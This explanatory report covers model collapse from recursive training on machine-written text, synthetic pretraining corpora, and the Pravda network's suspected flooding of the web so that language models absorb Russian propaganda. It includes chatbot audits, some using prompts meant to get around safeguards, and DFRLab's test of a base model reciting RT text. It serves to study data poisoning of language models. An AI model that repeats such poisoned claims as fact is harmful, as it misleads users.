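A subject's risk of being forgotten depends on how many reports about it a sample is likely to contain. A subject with one expected report is at immediate risk, while one with a hundred is safe for a long time. Suresh and colleagues found much the same pattern when they repeatedly trained simple word-sequence models on samples of a million tokens, starting from WikiText-2. They conclude that forgetting "takes a long time", at least in these models.

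A training corpus can contain billions of documents, so a subject that makes up one in 1,000 of them is in no danger of being lost through sampling. But much local news appears only once or twice. The county newspaper's report on its bridge and AP's automated story about a small company's quarter could both be missed by chance, like the drainage-board election in a sample of 1,000. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* makes the related point that content from cultural, linguistic and demographic minorities is also more likely to be rare.

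The word "never" is too strong for a real language model, though, because a neural network doesn't keep a tally of subjects. A model trained on text about elections and about drainage boards could write a passable report on a drainage-board election even if its training data included none, but it could not recover who won.

### Facts fail before fluency

Several later experiments suggest that a declining model fails in other ways before it produces gibberish that developers would notice. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) describes an experiment using WikiText-2 in which GPT-2 was repeatedly trained on its own output. The model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over different outputs, fell before its perplexity on real text rose. A developer watching only perplexity would have missed the first loss of variety.

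Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, tested factual knowledge. They retrained Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion weights, on 64-token passages based on WikiText-2. Models had written 25%, 50% or 100% of the passages. After each generation, the researchers asked 100 questions in each of five subjects, covering geography, history, religion and general facts.

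The paper describes three stages of collapse. At first the model keeps its knowledge. Then it gives wrong answers in the right format, often with high confidence. In the last stage, it stops following instructions and its text becomes incoherent. When all the training passages were machine-written, wrong answers appeared within a few generations and gibberish followed. When 25% were machine-written, wrong answers appeared much later, and the model still answered in the proper format.

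One question was about Spanish motives in the Americas, based on a passage about Hernando Cortés. The original model assigned a probability of 0.999 to the correct answer, expanding Spanish territory. By generation 6 of the 25% condition, the model answered "Escaping oppression at home" with a probability of 0.936, and wrote that the text "explicitly states" this. A reader without the passage could easily believe it.

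*ForTIFAI* (2025) gives a reason why coherent text can be so wrong. A language model writes one token at a time and cannot go back, so after one wrong word it continues as if the word were right. In the paper's example, a passage about the basketball player Michael Jordan discussing gambling on television turns into one about a three-point contest. Similarly, if a model wrongly writes that a council voted to keep a bridge open, its next sentence may well describe the traffic crossing it. A later model that trains on the article learns both claims.

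Keisha and colleagues' experiment supports this order of decline only weakly. They report no run with entirely human-written text, so some of the forgetting may come from repeatedly fine-tuning a small model, regardless of who wrote the passages. When they replaced the general Wikipedia passages with ones about religion, at the same share of machine-written text, accuracy on questions about religion fell about 15 times more slowly. Much of the original loss may therefore have come from training on other subjects. The Cortés example is also inconsistent, because generation 0 is the untouched model in all three conditions but gives a different answer in one of them. Still, wrong answers came earlier when the share of machine-written text was higher, which repeated fine-tuning alone would not explain.

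### What the result assumes

For the language-model experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on a small collection of text. They wrote that they could easily repeat it with larger models and without fine-tuning, but chose not to because of the carbon emissions. Pretraining on trillions of tokens is a very different process, and the experiment did not measure how much of the effect would carry over to it.

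The model that each generation starts from also matters. Shumailov and colleagues started later generations from their best-performing earlier model, and noted that this could make the collapse more pronounced. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a similar loop with 64-token passages, in which every generation started from the same base model and trained on a mix of real and machine-written text. The variety of the output declined only mildly over 50 generations.

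In the original loop, all of a model's output went into the next dataset. On the web, people choose some of what models write, correct some of it and discard the rest. *Technohybridism* (2026) treats this human selection as a separate loop from the closed technical one in the experiments. Selection could remove the worst errors, but an operator who publishes whatever attracts clicks may well select for something other than accuracy. The web also carries the output of many models, which need not share the same mistakes and gaps, while each model in the experiment learned from a single predecessor.

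The most important assumption is replacement. In the version without original text, each generation's dataset replaced the previous one, and human writing survived only in the prompts. The proofs also use data from only one generation at a time. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* notes that, in theory, complete replacement makes the loss of variance inevitable however capable the model is. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later work arguing that the severity of collapse depends on such strong assumptions.

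Machine-written text is far from completely replacing human text in real corpora, since people wrote most of the pages even in the August 2026 crawl. New machine-written pages are added to the human-written ones a developer already has. According to *Technohybridism*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported in 2024 that models can avoid collapse when data accumulate in this way.

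## Why collapse does not follow when human text is kept

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of retraining language models on their own output. The models got worse with every generation when new output replaced the old data, as in the original collapse experiment. They did not get worse when the researchers added new output to the old data, as happens in a web archive.

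### Five generations of council reports

The reason is easiest to see in linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of other numbers. Suppose a model predicts the length of a council report from ten facts about the meeting, such as how many motions the council debated. Even the best possible rule has errors with a standard deviation of 100 words, because reporters vary in how much they write. The first model learns its rule from 111 real reports. It then generates lengths for the same 111 meetings, adding random variation with the same standard deviation, and the second model learns from those lengths.

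Let d be the number of inputs, T the number of reports added in each generation, and σ² the variance of the random variation. The error is the average squared gap between a model's prediction and the best possible one. After n generations it is

replacing: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

accumulating: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The first formula comes from earlier work, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the second. In the example, the first factor is 10,000 × 10 / 100 = 1,000 squared words, which corresponds to a typical error of about 32 words.

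| Generation | Replace the data | Replace with a larger dataset each time | Accumulate the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,250 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 1,833 | 1,361 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 2,083 | 1,424 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 2,283 | 1,464 |
| Eventually | No limit | No limit | Below 1,645 |

When data accumulate, the lengths added in generation 5 make up a fifth of the dataset. Their random errors therefore shift the model a fifth as much as they would if those lengths were the whole dataset, and add a twenty-fifth as much squared error. Over all generations, the total squared error is proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. This limit holds even though real reports make up only 1% of the data by generation 100.

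The middle column is a control in which each model trains on as many examples as in the accumulating version, but all of them come from the previous model. The error grows much more slowly than with a fixed amount of data, but it still has no upper limit, so a larger dataset is not enough by itself to prevent collapse.

### Children's stories

For the language-model experiments, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models with 9 million to 126 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of about 470 million tokens of stories at a kindergarten reading level. They pretrained every generation from random weights, whereas the original experiment used fine-tuning. Each model then wrote a new dataset as large as TinyStories.

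They reported the average loss per token, which converts to these perplexities (lower is better):

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulating | Generation 4, replacing | Generation 10, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million weights | 6.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| The same, with less random sampling | 6.2 | 5.8 | 337 | About 19,000 |
| Llama 2, 126 million weights | 5.5 | 4.9 | 9.3 | Not tested |

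The second row shows results at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model choose likely tokens more often. The low temperature made the decline far worse when data were replaced but hardly mattered when they accumulated. This result also supports the suspicion that beam search, which also favors likely wording, caused some of the damage in the original experiment.

The accumulating models improved, but this is weak evidence that machine-written stories are good training material, because by generation 4 the models were training on four times as much text for four times as many steps. When the researchers trained the 9-million-weight model on an equally large dataset written entirely by its predecessor, perplexity rose to 8.8, so the original stories clearly helped.

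GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories in TinyStories, though, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original text but can't show that human text has a special advantage.

Average perplexity can also hide the loss of rare cases. In a separate experiment on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major ways, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear. Similarly, a news model might still write good council reports but no longer be able to write about drainage boards.

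Gerstgrasser and colleagues added no new original text after the first generation, which made their setting pessimistic. But it was also mild, because each generation added only one dataset's worth of output. They note that an earlier image experiment seemed to show collapse when each generation added twice as much data as had already accumulated.

### When more data stops helping

Keeping the original data does not always prevent collapse. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that under standard statistical assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data falls towards zero. They also proved that without some of those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly even with all the original data still in the training set. It isn't clear that large language models meet the assumptions.

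Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied a single round of training in which a fixed share p of the data comes from a model. For a linear model with a large dataset of n examples, the error is about

σ²d / n + p²c².

The first term is random error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. In the second, c² is the average squared difference between the outputs of the model-made source and the real source for the same input. This term doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more data in the same mix can't reduce it.

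In the council reports example, suppose the model-made lengths follow a rule that is typically wrong by 100 words. If 1% of the reports are model-made, the second term is 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1 squared word, or an error of one word. This matters only once the dataset reaches about 100,000 reports. If 24% are model-made, which is close to the estimated machine-written share of pages in a recent crawl, the error can never fall much below 24 words, and the second term exceeds the first before the dataset reaches 200 reports.

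Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse and stress that a share of machine-written text as small as 1% can cause it. That is correct in the sense that the model eventually stops improving, but it doesn't mean that 1% makes a model useless or that the model gets worse as it sees more of the mix. The theorem also applies to human-written text. Human reports from a country where councils work differently would have the same effect if they followed a different rule, because systematic errors don't average out.

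The formula also assumes a linear model, which has to fit one rule to all its data. A language model can use the rest of a page as context, and might learn to predict an unreliable site's articles differently from a reliable newspaper's.

To test the idea on language, the researchers mixed children's stories with imitations written by a small GPT-2 model and trained new models on the mix. When a moderate share of the mix was imitations, adding more data helped less. They expected improvement to stop eventually but did not show that it did. Another language model had written the "real" stories, as with TinyStories.

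Giving the model-made data less weight in the mix did not help in theory, because with a large dataset the best weight was close to zero. Retraining repeatedly on a mix of real data and the latest model's output restored the normal rate of improvement, but the results were still worse than with the real portion alone. Both methods also require the developer to know which data are real, and that is seldom possible with crawled news.

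These findings are compatible with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues. In the five-generation example, accumulation keeps the error below 1,645, but the same number of reports, all real, would have reduced it to about 184. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count the accumulation result as avoiding collapse because the error has a limit, but it is collapse by Dohmatob and colleagues' standard because five times as much data brought no improvement.

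### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Disagreements like this one led Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, to read 28 papers on the subject and list the definitions they used. They found eight, and some papers switched between them without saying so. They then gave their own forecast for future models that train on web text:

| What "collapse" means | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Average error rises catastrophically | Will not happen |
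| Average error rises at all | No separate forecast |
| Average error grows without limit | Will not happen |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | No separate forecast |
| Extra data helps less than it used to | May happen |
| Whole categories vanish or blur together | Will happen, to an unknown extent |
| Rare cases vanish | Will happen, to an unknown extent |
| Models produce things unlike any real data | No separate forecast |

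Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same result if they define collapse differently. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

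The bell-curve proof in the original paper mixes two effects. The spread shrinks to zero, and the expected distance from the original curve grows without limit. The distance grows because the average drifts, not because the spread shrinks.

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the most alarming results come from unrealistic settings. In practice, developers keep old text as they add new text, although the share written by humans falls. They also use more computing power and more data for each new model, and they filter the data better. The researchers gave more weight to studies that matched these conditions, and concluded that fears of useless future models were overstated.

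That weighting is a judgement by researchers who had an interest in it, since Schaeffer was also a lead author of the accumulation study. They also assume that machine-written text on the web will improve as models do. Content farms give reason to doubt this, because their operators may use the cheapest model available. The table also has no forecast for invented content, although false claims were common in the machine-written articles from the newspaper audit.

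A developer may not be able to train on all the data that has accumulated. *Collapse or Thrive* compares three ways of using the available data, in two statistical settings and in language-model fine-tuning, and supports the view that collapse is avoidable. Schaeffer and colleagues describe one arrangement in which all the data accumulate but each model trains on only a sample. The error seems to level off there too, but they knew of no proof that it must.

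### One real example in every batch

A May 2026 study in *Physical Review Letters* examined how little outside data a closed loop needs to avoid collapse. The preprint, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), analysed exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models that includes the bell curve.

Suppose a model has only one number, the probability that a council passes a motion. The model writes 50 reports, and the next model sets its probability to the share of motions passed in them. If this repeats, one outcome eventually disappears by chance, as with the drainage-board reports, and the probability stays at 1 or 0.

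If every batch also includes one real report, the model can't stay at 1, because a real report of a defeated motion will eventually arrive and move it away. Jangjoo and colleagues showed that one outside example per round can be enough to prevent collapse even when the number of machine-made examples grows towards infinity, although in ordinary statistics one example among infinitely many would make no difference.

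King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) announced that a single data point prevents collapse "in all cases". The preprint is more cautious, saying in its abstract that outside data "may" prevent collapse and in its text that the effect depends on the model and the source of the data.

A model that avoids collapse can still be far from accurate. Suppose a county holds an average of four council meetings a week, and a model of the weekly count trains on its own output plus one real count per round. By the paper's formula for such counts, the model's average would keep fluctuating around 4 indefinitely, staying between about 1.7 and 7.2 for 95% of the time. Adding more machine-made counts would not narrow that range. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks operate in a very different regime from the models they studied.

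### Scattered errors and shared errors

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, asked when a series of models can get better. In their simplified language model, each generation trains on a share α of new human text, and the rest comes from the previous model. With a large dataset of constant size, the error settles at about

E₀ / (1 − (1 − α)²),

where E₀ is the error of the first model, which trained only on human text. If 10% of the text is human, the final error is 5.3 times E₀. With 50% it is 1.33 times E₀, and with 76% only 1.06 times.

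If the dataset keeps growing and the human share stays above some minimum, the error falls to zero. The error can reach zero even if the human share shrinks towards zero, provided the share falls slowly enough and the dataset grows fast enough. However, the human text has to be new. Bakshi and Chakraborty argue that reusing old data can't make models better over time.

Their formula implies that filtering out machine-written text can increase a model's error. Suppose a perfect detector removed all the machine-written text from a dataset that was 76% human. The next model would have 24% less data, and the final error would be 1.32 times E₀ instead of 1.06. The error is higher in this case because the previous model's output still carries information from earlier human writing, and its errors are random.

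Dohmatob and colleagues' formula leads to the opposite advice for large datasets, because it assumes that the machine-made data are wrong in a consistent direction. For news, the harm therefore depends heavily on whether models make different mistakes or repeat the same one. If models misreport a thousand council votes, each in a different way, other text may outweigh many of the errors, whereas a content farm's many versions of one false story all share the same error.

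Most of this theory follows a single line of models. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, instead treats contamination as a disease that passes between models and training corpora. Models infect corpora by writing text, and corpora infect the models that train on them. Filtering a corpus or retraining a model counts as recovery. Contamination persists if the reproduction number is above 1:

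R = √(β_D β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M))).

Here β is the monthly rate of infection, γ of recovery and μ of replacement by new corpora or models. D and M mark the rates for data and models. Wang's main scenario gives R = 2.62, the optimistic one 1.10 and the pessimistic one 6.63. In the main scenario, detection alone would bring R down to 1 only if the monthly rate of cleaning corpora rose from about 0.10 to 0.80.

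These numbers are rough guesses, and Wang calls the scenarios illustrative. For example, Wang based the cleaning rate on detectors that catch 85% of machine-written text and run on about 12% of platforms. A value above 1 means only that contaminated corpora and models remain in circulation, and it doesn't measure how much worse the models are.

In Wang's experiments with GPT-2, the share of human text mattered much more than the number of models that produced the machine-written text. Using several models instead of one improved perplexity by about 2 points when all the training text was machine-written, but made no difference when half of it was human-written.

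### Why developers write their own training text

Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text they have a model write for that purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a standard part of training and notes that several recent models used hundreds of billions of tokens of it. Developers use it because the supply of web text has levelled off and because a model can rewrite a rambling page in a form that is easier to learn from.

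Their own dataset, FinePhrase, contains 486 billion tokens of rewritten web text. To choose a method, they trained models with 1.2 billion weights on 21 billion tokens each. In most runs, half of the tokens were original FineWeb pages that a classifier had rated highly for educational value, and the other half were rewritten versions of such pages. They then averaged the models' scores on 12 tests:

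| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Highly rated FineWeb pages only | 11.82 |
| DCLM, the best web corpus they tested | 13.77 |
| Half FineWeb, half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| Half FineWeb, half rewritten as tutorials | 14.30 |
| Half FineWeb, half rewritten as tables | 14.83 |
| Half FineWeb, half rewritten as maths problems | 15.31 |

A larger writing model didn't help much. Maths problems written by the one-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3 led to a score of 15.31, and those written by the 27-billion-weight version led to 14.76. This suggests that the benefit comes more from the new format than from knowledge the writing model adds. Some of the benefit may also come from the tests, which include maths problems and questions about tables.

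*It's All Training*, published in September 2026, describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that models wrote from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. It consists largely of questions and answers, often with the reasoning in between. The researchers trained a model with about 600 million weights on SYNTH, an identical one on English Wikipedia, and another on a collection of educational PDFs. The SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 percentage points higher than the other two on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open questions, even after the other two had extra training in how to answer.

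The SYNTH model was also fairly accurate on the subjects covered in its training data. When the researchers asked it questions on 500 of these subjects, Wikipedia supported 79.3% of the claims they could check against it. The figure was 65.7% for Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size trained on more than 200 times as many tokens.

That knowledge was narrow. A larger SYNTH model declined to answer questions about 67% of subjects outside its source articles, and its accuracy on the rest fell from 82% to 62%. A comparable model trained on web text declined 7% and was 81% accurate. A developer who relied on such a corpus would have to deliberately add local news, such as each county's bridge closures.

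Niklaus and colleagues tested an earlier release of SYNTH and got a very different result. It scored 10.03, below every other corpus they tested except low-rated FineWeb pages. The two teams used different tests, models and amounts of training, so their scores don't show which corpus is better. But a synthetic corpus can evidently look excellent in one evaluation and poor in another.

### Rewriting, checking and selecting

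In the original loop, the ninth generation's training text was nine steps away from Wikipedia. SYNTH's factual answers are only one step away, because the model that wrote them was given the source passage. A mistake in one answer doesn't become the source of the next. The recipe still depends on human writing, both the Wikipedia articles and the text used to train the models that rewrote them.

Checking can bring in information that the writing model lacked. For SYNTH's arithmetic problems, software changes the numbers in a template and recalculates the answer, so the answer doesn't depend on a language model's guess. News is harder to check, but even an imperfect check can help a lot. Suppose a model writes 1,000 articles and 410 contain a false claim, the rate in the newspaper audit. If a checker rejects 90% of the articles with false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones, about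 600 articles remain, and 41 of them, or 7%, have false claims.

The effect of selection depends on what the developer selects for. Niklaus and colleagues kept the formats that produced better models. Unlike a developer who crawls the web, they also knew exactly which half of each mix was synthetic and could have changed the proportion or removed it.

Having a model rewrite human articles is not a safeguard by itself, since content farms and some newspapers do this too. The rewrite may never have been checked against the original, and the original may not be in the corpus. If the rewrite of a council report misstates the vote, a later model cannot determine which version came first.

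### Better models on a web with more machine-written text

The machine-written share of Common Crawl grew roughly tenfold between late 2021 and August 2026, while language models became far more capable. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* notes that model collapse has not happened in a deployed AI system. This is good evidence against the most dramatic prediction, that a modest amount of machine-written text would soon make new models useless.

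It is not a controlled test, because almost everything else changed too. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens with about 2,000 graphics processors, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion with 16,000, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. Developers also improved their filters and training methods and added synthetic data of their own. Gains from these changes could easily hide a loss from machine-written web pages, and nobody knows how good the same models would have been without those pages. Average test scores could also keep rising while models learned less about subjects that only a few local newspapers cover.

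## The Pravda network and propaganda in training text

Data poisoning is deliberate, unlike model collapse, which can happen by accident. In news, the best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that automatically republish Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, argued in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) that the network was probably aimed mainly at software. It used the term "LLM grooming" for the suspected tactic of flooding the web with articles so that large language models absorb and repeat their claims.

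### Who runs it and how it works

Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and identified its administrator as TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. TigerWeb's owner, Yevgeny Shevchenko, had worked for a company that built websites for Crimea's Russian-backed government, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst also traced the sites to a Crimean IT company, as DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) reports.

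The network's software copies items from Russian news outlets and pro-Russian channels on the messaging service Telegram, translates them and posts them on sites aimed at particular countries, languages or politicians. The network has no reporters and publishes nothing original. The translations can be poor. For example, a Chinese article on the site for Taiwan spelled BRICS, the group of countries, as "BRIKS", the Russian abbreviation in Latin letters.

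DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* (2025) lists the sources that the network's articles cite most often. The state news agency TASS is cited in 136,000 articles, RIA Novosti in 99,000, and the state broadcaster RT in 54,000. One French-language Telegram channel is cited almost as often as RT. New articles appear around the clock, which suggests automation.

The Pravda network mostly translates existing text, unlike content farms that ask a language model to invent stories. The network's false claims usually come from its sources.

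### The figure of 3.6 million articles

NewsGuard's figure of 3.6 million articles published by the network in 2024 is a projection from a few days in early 2025. The American Sunlight Project picked ten of the network's 97 sites at random and found that they published an average of 213 articles each in 48 hours. It scaled this up to about 20,000 articles every two days for the whole network, or more than 3.6 million a year.

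Ten sites are a small sample when output varies so much between sites. The site for Guinea-Bissau published 3 articles in its 48 hours, while the Serbian-language site published 1,112, more than half of the sample's total. Without the Serbian-language site, the same method gives about 2 million articles a year. The site aimed at the United States was not in the sample, but it published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. Adding it would have raised the estimate to about 9 million.

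CheckFirst later collected article records directly from the sites' systems. By April 2025 it had counted 3.7 million articles going back to the summer of 2023. The count left out some sites aimed at Ukrainian cities, but it still suggests that the 2024 total was well below 3.6 million.

*Link by link* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, put the network's total at more than 6 million articles that November. If this count and the earlier one cover roughly the same sites, the network added about 2.3 million articles in seven months, a rate of 3.9 million a year. The widely cited figure therefore seems about right as a yearly rate for 2025.

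### Are models the target?

Hardly anyone reads the sites. The one aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, which lasted 29 seconds on average. Based on its publishing rate a few weeks later, it was putting out about 56 articles for every visit. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites have no search function, and scrolling sometimes doesn't work.

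The pages are much easier for software to use. Viginum found that the operators had optimised them for search engines. The main English site also publishes a sitemap, a list of page addresses that a crawler can work through. The operators left the scrolling problems unfixed, so they were probably not trying to attract loyal human readers.

NewsGuard also cites a January 2025 talk in Moscow by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces pro-Russian propaganda. Dougan said that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Dougan's remark shows that a propagandist had the idea, but he is known for a separate set of fake local news sites, and NewsGuard gives no evidence that he spoke for the Pravda network's operators.

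The American Sunlight Project itself suggests two other motives. The operators may want to saturate the web so that people, including journalists and Wikipedia editors, come across the claims. They may also want each claim to appear in several seemingly independent places, since people tend to believe what they hear repeatedly. They have had some success on Wikipedia, where DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. Developers often train models on Wikipedia, so this is another possible route into training text, though a link alone doesn't contain the article's claim.

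The network's start date is also disputed. As evidence of LLM grooming, the American Sunlight Project says the network appeared in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. But the same report elsewhere dates the founding to early 2022, and NewsGuard dates it to April 2022. If either 2022 date is right, chatbots can't have been the original reason for the network, although they may have become one later.

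Another possible explanation is that the Pravda network was built to justify a budget. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, note that Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence for this reason. A contractor who had to show high article counts might build something very like the Pravda network, whether or not any person or model read it.

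The design is good evidence that the operators want software to find their pages, but weaker evidence that they were targeting language models rather than search engines. Crawlers collect the pages whichever one the operators intended.

### One in three answers, or one in twenty

NewsGuard's audit of March 2025 made the network famous. Its analysts gave ten chatbots three prompts about each of 15 false claims that the network had spread. Of the 450 answers, 151 repeated the false claim, 217 debunked it and 82 did neither. One false claim was that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. When asked why he had banned it, six of the ten chatbots answered as if the ban were real.

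Alyukov and colleagues ran a test on April 22, 2025, and got a very different result. They entered 13 prompts into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, using four instances of each chatbot in each city.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 45 (15 claims, three prompts each) | 13 (each entered 32 times) |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
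| Answers counted as repeating or supporting a false claim | 151 (34%) | 21 (5%) |
| Answers linking to the Pravda network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

Much of the gap comes from how the researchers classified the answers. Suppose a chatbot says that Zelensky has reportedly banned Truth Social but that the reports are unconfirmed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat. Alyukov and colleagues asked only whether an answer confirmed the claim, so they would probably have counted this answer among the 95% that did not confirm it.

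NewsGuard also used three kinds of prompt for each claim: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt designed to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. A chatbot that writes a false story on request has failed a safety test, but that is little evidence of what it would tell someone who simply asked about the claim. NewsGuard did not publish results for each kind of prompt. If the third kind had produced 90 of the 151 false answers, 20% of the other 300 answers would have been false.

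Alyukov and colleagues reused five of NewsGuard's prompts. They added five about very specific claims from Pravda articles and three about broad claims that reputable media had already debunked, which probably lowered their overall rate. They also tested fewer and better-known chatbots. They ran their tests several weeks after the publicity around NewsGuard's audit, so some developers may have blocked the network's sites by then.

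The two studies' figures for how often chatbots linked to the network are much closer, at 12% and 8%. The chatbots seem to have found its pages at broadly similar rates in both tests, so the wide gap in false answers probably comes more from the prompts, the choice of chatbots and the scoring than from how widely the network appeared in search results.

Neither percentage measures how often ordinary users meet Russian propaganda, because both teams deliberately asked about claims the network had spread. The samples are also smaller than they look. Each prompt in Alyukov and colleagues' study accounts for 32 answers, or nearly 8% of the total, so replacing two or three prompts could have changed the result considerably.

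NewsGuard also had a commercial interest in the subject. Four days after the audit appeared, NewsGuard (2025) launched a paid service to protect AI models from foreign influence operations. That doesn't make the audit wrong, but Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard did not release its full set of prompts, which makes the audit hard to check. They published the materials needed to repeat their own audit.

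### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to the network mainly to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover, so poor sources dominate. Of the 34 answers with links, 14 came from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from the narrow prompts modelled on Pravda articles, such as ones about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The prompts about broad, widely debunked claims produced no links.

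A small invented story can easily create a void. If a website falsely claims that a bridge in a rural county has collapsed, no newspaper has any reason to report that it is still standing. When someone asks a chatbot about the collapse, the only pages its search can find are false.

The lack of reliable coverage can't fully explain the links, because almost all of them came from Copilot. ChatGPT hardly ever linked to the network, even though reliable coverage was just as scarce for it. Whether a chatbot links to the network must also depend on which pages its search returns and which of those it uses.

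Data voids and LLM grooming can work together, although Alyukov and colleagues present data voids as an alternative to grooming. They argue that an operator trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, while the Pravda network copies almost everything. But copying almost everything also fills many voids, even if nobody targeted them.

The lookup experiment on disputed territories by Li and colleagues suggests what can happen when one side supplies all the sources. When a model could look up only the state media of the country linked to the question's language, its answers differed more between languages than when it could look up the media of all the countries claiming the territory. The mixed sources did not make the answers more accurate. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may handle such sources better.

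### Lookup or training

Neither audit can show whether the network has affected any model's training, because most or all of the chatbots tested could search the web. A chatbot that links to a Pravda article has evidently looked it up. One of NewsGuard's questions was about a staged video of Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump, which Pravda sites reported in February 2025. NewsGuard published its results on March 6, and no developer could realistically have added the story to a corpus, trained a model on it and released that model in two weeks.

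NewsGuard's report conflates retrieval with training. It describes the network as infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve, but explains the danger as saturation of their training data. The 33% figure is at most evidence about retrieval, and it partly reflects how chatbots respond to leading questions.

Answers without Pravda links are harder to explain. In Alyukov and colleagues' study, only 4 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim backed it with a Pravda link. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21, although nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. Gemini could have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training or accepted what the question implied.

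Alyukov and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence for LLM grooming. Their results support that conclusion reasonably well for cases where models look up information. But a model that had learned a claim in training could repeat it without linking to anything, so the fact that links are rare is not evidence that training text is free of propaganda. Neither team compared models trained with and without the network's articles.

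### Forty thousand pages in Common Crawl

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl for pages from the network's main English site. The entire archive held 37 such pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the site's sitemap and partly to Common Crawl giving the domain a higher value. But the crawler had collected only a small part of the site, which had published 257,800 articles by April 2025.

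Even if every page passed the developer's filters, forty thousand pages of 600 tokens each would come to 24 million tokens, or about one in every 625,000 tokens in a corpus of ordinary size (15 trillion tokens). DFRLab argues that their presence will "almost certainly" skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That is possible for an obscure subject on which the network supplies most of the text, but it seems much less likely for the war in Ukraine as a whole, because people have written so much about it.

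### What one model could recite

DFRLab also tested whether propaganda had reached a finished model. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. A base model has not been fine-tuned, so it continues whatever text it receives. The researchers gave it the opening of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest.

| Text | What Common Crawl held | What the model did |
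|---|---|---|
| RT article on alleged US biological laboratories in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Completed it almost word for word |
| Articles from RRN, a site in the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | Did not reproduce them |
| Articles on sites run by Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms | Pages without the article text | Did not reproduce them |
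| Press release for a Chinese state television documentary | Readable text | Completed it almost word for word |

Glassbridge's articles did not get into the archive because its sites load them with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run. The same firms distributed press releases as ordinary web text, and the model could reproduce one of those.

The model reproduced the RT article so closely that it had almost certainly trained on it or on copies of it. The 17 archived copies probably helped, because models memorise repeated passages much more easily. But completing an article from its opening doesn't show that the model would present the article's claims as true. A model can recite a politician's speech and still give the opposing view when asked whether the speech was accurate. DFRLab did not report how the model answered when asked directly about the laboratories.

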